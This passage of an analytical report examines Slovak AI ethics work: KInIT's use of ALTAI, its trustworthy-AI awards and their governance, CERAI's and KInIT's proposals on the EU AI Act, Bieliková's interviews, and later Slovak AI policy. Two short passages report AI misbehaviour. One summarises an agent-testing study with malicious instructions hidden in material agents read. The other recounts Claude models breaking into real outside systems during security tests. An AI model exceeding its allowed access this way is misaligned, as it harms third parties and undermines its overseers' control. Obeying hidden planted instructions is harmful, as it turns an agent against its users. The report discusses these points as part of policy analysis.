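Some researchers have tried to make the list more concrete. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, attaches measures to ALTAI's requirements and labels each measure as technical, organisational or both. This addresses the same gap as KInIT's countermeasures, but a ready-made catalogue is less specific than measures a team chooses for its own product.

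In *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (2025), Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum (another former member of the AI HLEG), combined a questionnaire with measurements. They cut ALTAI to 36 questions with graded answers and made it interactive, apparently overlooking that ALTAI already had a web tool. They also tested credit-scoring models on a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applications.

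The most accurate of the five models the researchers tested was also the least robust. On ordinary data, it scored 95.5 on a measure of how well it separates good from bad credit risks, where 50 is no better than chance. After the researchers made small, deliberately misleading changes to the applications, its score fell to 52.9. A company could easily have missed this weakness while answering ALTAI's questions about accuracy and security in good faith.

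There seem to be few published applications of ALTAI to generative AI or to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, concludes that what trustworthy autonomy means depends on context. This fits KInIT's emphasis on adapting the assessment, but interviews cannot establish which method works best.

Research on agents has tended to observe behaviour instead. *AgentAudit* (2026) tested five language models on nine tasks in settings such as banking and email. Some tasks included attacks, like malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Each model attempted each task only once, which is too few attempts to measure reliability, and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the five models tested, judged every run. Even so, such a trial can show whether an attack works, whereas ALTAI mainly records whether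 the developer has considered attacks. Trials cannot replace questions about who will be harmed or how they can complain, so the two approaches are best used together.

### The AI Awards

Since 2023 KInIT has also applied the seven requirements in a national award for trustworthy AI. Bieliková presented it at the ITAPA conference. According to ITAPA's *Announcement of the AI Awards*, the organisers wanted to recognise and map good examples rather than hold a traditional competition. Bieliková has since said the award is meant to show that trustworthiness "is not a barrier to innovation".

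KInIT's *AI Awards* (2023) describes the procedure for the first edition of the awards. Companies and individuals could enter a system they had developed if they were Slovak or worked with foreign partners on the Slovak market. Registration ran until 9 February 2024. A jury of CERAI members and representatives of Hopero, a Slovak innovation hub that helps organisations adopt AI, then evaluated the entries in two rounds. The winner, called the laureate, received publicity and an expert evaluation of the winning system.

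More than two dozen applicants entered, and five reached the final. KInIT's *AI AWARDS 2026* (2026) lists the laureates so far:

- AI:Dental (2024) makes software that helps dentists interpret X-rays. The committee recognised its effort to cover several of the requirements.
- TrollWall AI (2025) detects harmful comments on social media and can hide them automatically. It had been a finalist and won a special prize the year before.
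- DAITABLE (2026) makes a chatbot with several AI agents that analyses industrial energy use.

DAITABLE's entry is a rare public example of a system of AI agents being judged against the seven requirements. In an interview for KInIT's *AI Awards Finalist*, the company's team lead, Tomáš Tánczos, said that language models tend to produce false figures when they summarise long series of measurements. DAITABLE's agents therefore receive only the column headings and one sample row. They write analysis code that runs separately on the full data, and the user receives charts and the underlying data along with the answer.

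This sensible design addresses both privacy and reliability, and it is much more specific than a promise to be accurate. However, the agents can still write the wrong analysis. The description comes from the company itself, and KInIT's announcements of the award do not include test results or scores.

The entrants chose to apply, and companies that had neglected ethics had little reason to do so. The award is therefore evidence that some Slovak firms take the requirements seriously, and it gives other developers examples to copy, but it cannot show how common such firms are or whether it changed anyone's behaviour. KInIT writes that the first three years show a growing number of Slovak solutions with high ethical standards, but it gives no applicant numbers for 2025 or 2026, and there were five finalists in each of the first two years and four in the third.

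The organisers also have close ties to one another. Bieliková leads KInIT and chairs CERAI, and KInIT is a partner in Hopero. CERAI and Hopero supplied all the jurors.

KInIT had worked with the first laureate before the award existed. KInIT's *AI Dental* describes workshops with AID, the start-up behind the product, in which the team used ALTAI and a human rights assessment. *Trustworthy AI in dental care beyond Artificial Intelligence Act* (Slosiarová, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2023) draws on the assessment of a dental imaging system and finds that compliance with the planned AI Act would leave several risks unaddressed. The four authors, one of whom worked at AID, presented the paper in June 2023, five months before registration for the award opened. In June 2024, soon after AI:Dental won, AID and KInIT published a joint report, *Healthcare Innovation and Artificial Intelligence in European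 Union* (Shebanova, Mesarčík and Slosiarová, 2024).

Juraj Podroužek, who co-wrote both the dental paper and the 2022 paper on ALTAI, later chaired the award's expert committee. It is unclear whether he judged the 2024 entries or whether anyone recused themselves. Without published scores or a record of recusals, outsiders cannot tell how much AI:Dental's win owed to its merits and how much to its familiarity with the organisers, though a company that has already been through an ethical assessment may well deserve an award for responsible AI.

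There is no known KInIT assessment of TrollWall AI or DAITABLE from before their wins. Innovatrics and Elv.ai, whose systems KInIT has assessed, were finalists in 2024 and 2025 but did not win. Elv.ai lost to TrollWall AI, which works in the same field. This is mild evidence against favouritism, but the Elv.ai workshops may have come after the award, and Innovatrics entered a different product from the one in its workshops.

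## What Bieliková and the Slovak ethics committee asked of lawmakers and told the public

In 2021, a year before she co-wrote the paper on ALTAI's shortcomings, Bieliková and three KInIT colleagues asked the EU to mention ALTAI in the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April. Their paper, *Stance on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (Mesarčík, Soľárová et al.), presented KInIT's comments on ten parts of the draft. It is the closest thing to a statement of Bieliková's own position on the law, although it doesn't indicate which parts she wrote.

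### KInIT's position on the draft AI Act

The draft banned a few practices, and most of its duties applied to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the law's requirements, before putting it on the market. Ethics appeared only in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no duties of their own.

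KInIT wanted the recitals to recognise ALTAI and providers to assess ethical risks as a binding part of the conformity assessment. The binding assessment would have mattered far more, because it would have applied to companies that would never volunteer to fill in a questionnaire or enter an award. But KInIT did not explain who would judge the assessment or what would count as failing it. This is a serious gap, because a regulator would struggle to block a product over answers to questions that KInIT's own team later called vague.

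Remote biometric systems recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. The draft banned the police from using them in real time in public spaces, with exceptions, and treated other uses as high-risk. Several organisations and EU bodies wanted a general ban. KInIT thought this would waste an opportunity, especially for security at airports and sports events, and preferred precise rules on matters such as a system's purpose and how long it keeps data.

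Mesarčík and colleagues compared the technology to showing an identity card at the entrance to a building where entries are logged. The comparison is weak because a camera, unlike a card check, can identify people without their knowledge. Forced recognition was also the highest-scoring risk in the matrix Bieliková co-wrote a year later.

On most other subjects, KInIT wanted the law to be stricter. The Commission's draft required people who used deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to label them. KInIT argued that labels were not enough because people tend to believe what is familiar and easy to process, even after fact-checkers have disputed it. It therefore wanted deepfakes classified as high-risk and the rules extended to machine-written text.

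KInIT also proposed adding three areas to the high-risk list: the environment and climate, transport, and systems that profit from the attention disinformation attracts. It wanted some duties to apply to AI systems already on the market, which the draft mostly exempted unless their design or purpose changed significantly. It opposed letting member states exempt public authorities from fines. It also supported a stronger EU body because some countries might lack the staff to supervise large international platforms.

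### CERAI's proposals of 2022

The Slovak Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatisation (MIRRI) set up CERAI as an independent body. On 25 May 2021, CERAI's members approved a founding statement, *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*. They planned to comment on regulation, help prepare legislation, raise awareness and draw attention to responsible uses of AI. They defined trustworthy AI by the same three components as the AI HLEG.

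The exact dates of Bieliková's term as chair are unclear. Mesarčík and colleagues already called her the chair in 2021, and SAPIE's *Maria Bieliková*, a biography for a 2023 event, did too. KInIT's undated profile still calls her the chair, but its wording is the same as in 2021, so it may be out of date. Juraj Podroužek, who co-wrote the 2021 position, was on the committee then, but KInIT's *Juraj Podrouzek* describes his membership in the past tense ("was a member").

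The committee discussed the AI Act at meetings in February and March 2022, then adopted nine points in a written vote (CERAI, 2022). It did not publish the vote count or any dissenting opinions, so the points are the committee's position and not necessarily Bieliková's on every detail. The committee worked from a compromise text by Slovenia, which had held the presidency of the Council, where EU governments negotiate legislation.

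CERAI's proposal on biometric identification would have affected the police most. The draft distinguished between identifying people in real time and doing so later, for instance by running facial recognition on yesterday's recordings. CERAI wanted to remove this distinction from the paragraphs on safeguards and prior authorisation, which would have required the police to get permission in both cases. CERAI gave no reasons, but a wrong identification can harm someone just as seriously when the police make it a day later.

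CERAI also suggested distinguishing public spaces from "semi-public" ones with controlled access, and classifying biometric identification in semi-public spaces as high-risk. It wanted the ban on manipulative AI to cover substantial economic harm and threats to democracy, and it proposed a definition of "subliminal techniques", which the draft prohibited but did not define.

Two more proposals resemble KInIT's. One would classify deepfake generators as high-risk while keeping the labelling duty, and the other would require people to disclose when a machine wrote a text that seems human. The overlap in membership makes it plausible that these ideas came from KInIT, but CERAI did not attribute them to anyone.

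Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that can lead to unfair treatment. The Slovenian text no longer limited the ban on it to public authorities, and CERAI agreed that the ban should apply to everyone.

### How the requests compare with the AI Act

The last column of the table describes the AI Act as lawmakers adopted it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

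| Request | Who asked | Result in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name ALTAI in the recitals | Mesarčík and colleagues | Partly. Recitals 7, 27 and 165 refer to the Ethics Guidelines, but not to ALTAI. |
| Make ethical-risk assessment a binding part of conformity assessment | Mesarčík and colleagues | No. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights. Article 95 leaves the Guidelines to voluntary codes. |
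| Precise rules instead of a general ban on remote biometrics | Mesarčík and colleagues | Largely. Article 5 bans real-time police use in public spaces, with exceptions. Other remote identification is generally high-risk. |
| End the distinction between real-time and later identification | CERAI | No. Article 26 does require authorisation for some later police searches. |
| Treat biometric identification in semi-public spaces as high-risk | CERAI | Largely. The high-risk list covers remote identification without separating public from semi-public spaces. |
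| Treat deepfake generators as high-risk | Both | No. Article 50 requires disclosure. |
| Require disclosure of machine-written text | Both | Partly. Article 50 covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. |
| Ban social scoring by anyone | CERAI | Yes. Article 5 covers public and private bodies. |

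KInIT's most ambitious request therefore failed. The nearest equivalent is the rights assessment in Article 27, but it is separate from the conformity assessment and applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. An ordinary private company that uses software to rank job applicants does not have to carry one out, even though recruitment software is on the high-risk list.

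The matches are poor evidence of Slovak influence. The social-scoring ban already applied to everyone in the text CERAI was commenting on, and the Commission's first draft already had the basic structure of the biometric rules. Others had also asked for closer ties to the AI HLEG's work. Mesarčík and colleagues supported their position by citing European Parliament conclusions and, on ALTAI's absence from the draft, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI. CERAI may have influenced the Slovak government's position in the Council, but no known document links any provision to the committee or KInIT.

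### The 2023 statement on generative AI

CERAI returned to the subject after ChatGPT brought generative AI to the general public. It adopted its *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with 13 recommendations, in another written vote and published it on 20 June 2023.

Several of the committee's recommendations concern people who use chatbots. The committee wanted legal protection for children and other vulnerable groups. It also wanted a notice, visible throughout a conversation, that the user is dealing with a machine whose output may be false. It was particularly worried about anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as a person, and cited reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots. But it thought users who ignored guidelines or knowingly shared private information should share the blame with companies.

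CERAI also recommended that companies tell regulators where their training data comes from, with no exception for trade secrets, respect intellectual property, and pay data labelers and content moderators fairly. It wanted generative AI classified as high-risk, with a conformity assessment supervised by independent bodies. Lawmakers instead created separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, including a public summary of the training content and a policy on copyright.

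In its explanation, CERAI told companies to follow the principles of the AI HLEG or other international organisations, and called transparency, privacy, fairness and human oversight the most urgent. All four come from the AI HLEG's seven requirements. This is fairly direct evidence that the group's framework reached Slovak policy advice, but CERAI did not mention ALTAI or recommend a particular way to check compliance.

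The most contentious part of the statement dealt with more distant risks. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. CERAI welcomed the debate but thought a temporary or permanent ban would be ineffective. It also thought sensational coverage of human extinction was distracting the public and politicians from "substantially more pressing" risks.

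CERAI had good reasons to concentrate on present harms, because it could point to people the technology had already affected and propose rules for companies. But it offered no evidence that concern about extinction had reduced attention to those harms, and it did not explain why a pause would fail. A better argument against a pause is that governments would struggle to verify it and any company that ignored it would gain an advantage.

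Many researchers also disagreed with CERAI about extinction. Three weeks before the statement, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had signed a declaration that reducing this risk should be a global priority. People who share their view argue that waiting for clear evidence of an irreversible harm may mean acting too late. The two concerns also overlap, because the security measures and independent audits that CERAI wanted could help with both.

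Events in 2026 made part of the contrary case more concrete. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The incidents were far less serious than extinction, but they show that CERAI needed to consider harms beyond false information, loss of privacy and deliberate misuse.

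### What Bieliková has said in interviews

Bieliková made her most detailed recent comments in two interviews after she won the 2024 ESET Science Award. *The Slovak Spectator* published the first on 23 December 2024, with support from the foundation of ESET, a Slovak cybersecurity company. ESET, which is a partner of KInIT, runs the website that published the second. Neither interviewer challenged her much, but her answers are longer than the short summaries of her other appearances.

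In *Slovak computer scientist*, Beňo (2024) asked Bieliková how far people can trust AI. She replied that trust "needs to be earned gradually" and usually depends on people being open and having no hidden agenda. She thought that AI systems have no agenda, but that the people who sell and use them do. She added that systems should be ethical and robust, two of the AI HLEG's three components of trustworthy AI. She also compared trustworthiness to user experience, saying that developers no longer debate whether a digital product should be pleasant to use, and that users increasingly expect it to be trustworthy too.

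Her focus on human agendas suits deepfakes and political manipulation well. She told Beňo that one of the biggest threats was using AI to influence people's opinions without their noticing. That focus is less helpful for the 2026 break-ins, because neither the developer nor the testers wanted the models to enter those systems. Such unintended harm falls under the AI HLEG's robustness component.

The other interview, by WeLiveSecurity, is undated but appears to be from early 2025. Bieliková said that society was not ready for AI to automate human skills on this scale. She did not think it was possible to slow development "without a paradigm shift", because of global competition and the concentration of wealth in private companies. This differs somewhat from CERAI's objection to a pause, because she was describing what she considered feasible and did not say that a slower pace would be undesirable.

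Bieliková does not expect AI development to slow, so she wants independent research and limits on use. She argued for spending at least as much on studying how AI affects people as on the technology itself, and for testing models beyond the standard tests their creators use. KInIT, for example, studies how readily language models generate disinformation, including disinformation tailored to individuals. Because this work brings companies no direct income, she thinks public and private funders need to share the cost.

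Some of the limits she had in mind would protect children. She pointed out that countries ban alcohol sales to young people but often let children talk to AI systems, even though children can easily mistake these systems for something human and trust them without question. CERAI had expressed the same concern in 2023. She did not propose an age limit for chatbots in either interview, or say who should enforce one.

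She spoke more cautiously about regulation. She told Beňo that Europe had to balance the uncertainty of a new technology against the desire to explore it, and that this applied to the people who check compliance as well as to researchers. Her example was auditing social media with artificial accounts, which can reveal bias, but researchers have to make sure the accounts do not influence real users. KInIT's *Mária Bieliková about the future of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the need for regulation among the subjects of her January 2024 interview with the Slovak technology site Živé.sk, so her support for some regulation was not new.

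Her language about AI's abilities has become significantly more measured. In January 2024 she called AI "absolutely stupid", and that December she told Beňo that a language model "has no understanding of what it is doing at all". In the WeLiveSecurity interview, she discussed OpenAI's o3, which had just achieved much better results on a test of unfamiliar tasks. She said that AI had "a certain level of intelligence", meaning the ability to solve complex problems, but still thought it lacked real understanding and consciousness. Later models are far more capable than those she was discussing, and she is not known to have revisited the question in 2026.

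According to STVR's *The AI of the future*, Bieliková said in an undated interview on Slovak public radio that AI could bring great benefits or become a surveillance tool, depending on who controls it and which ethical principles guide its development now.

### Evidence from Czechia and elsewhere in Central Europe

Bieliková has also spoken to Czech audiences. KInIT's *Artificial intelligence in war conflicts and on the internet* describes a Czech Television appearance in which she discussed whether AI weapons are sufficiently regulated and whether AI could start a nuclear war on its own, but it does not give her answers. Dvojklik.cz's *Informatička* introduces an interview in which she calls for more thought about trust, ethics and responsibility. Both sources are undated.

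These appearances show that Czech media regarded her as an expert worth interviewing, but not that she affected Czech policy. KInIT also has a regional connection through Ivan Srba, who sat on the board of CEDMO, a digital media network covering Slovakia, Czechia and Poland, according to a copy of MIRRI's expert directory from Monitora (2022). No government or regulator elsewhere in Central Europe is known to have adopted Bieliková's proposals.

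### Slovak AI policy since 2025

On 18 December 2025, MIRRI and the Slovak government's plenipotentiary for AI, Radoslav Štefánek, completed *Vízia AI pre Slovensko*, a document meant to prepare a national AI strategy. Its introduction opens with a quotation from Bieliková about AI's growing influence on work and entertainment, but the document does not mention the seven requirements, ALTAI or the Ethics Guidelines.

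MIRRI still covers some of the same subjects. It wants common technical, security and ethical standards for AI in government, better data, and a new law to protect children online, including from deepfakes. Its main priorities, however, are data centres, more efficient public administration and economic growth. The quotation is a sign of Bieliková's public standing, but weak evidence that the ministry used her ethical framework.

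MIRRI proposed a considerably stronger role for CERAI than commenting on draft laws. The committee would help protect human rights when the state introduces AI, and could give opinions on national projects where AI plays a key part. The ministry planned to examine the idea by the end of June 2026, but it is unclear whether it changed the committee's mandate or whether CERAI met that year.

Meanwhile, the government made other advisers more prominent. Vláda SR's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády Slovenskej republiky pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025) made the plenipotentiary for AI an advisory body to the government. Vláda SR's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026) set up a council for digital transformation and AI in April 2026, with 42 voting members from ministries, regulators, business, universities, trade unions and civil society.

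CERAI has no seat on the council, and the statute does not mention it. The committee could still contribute, because members can invite guests and the council can form working groups. Štefánek, who sits on the council without a vote, emphasised industry when discussing Slovakia's prospects in June 2026. Teraz.sk's *Splnomocnenec Štefánek* (2026) reported that he saw great potential in connecting data centres with the car industry, which might one day make autonomous vehicles or humanoid robots.
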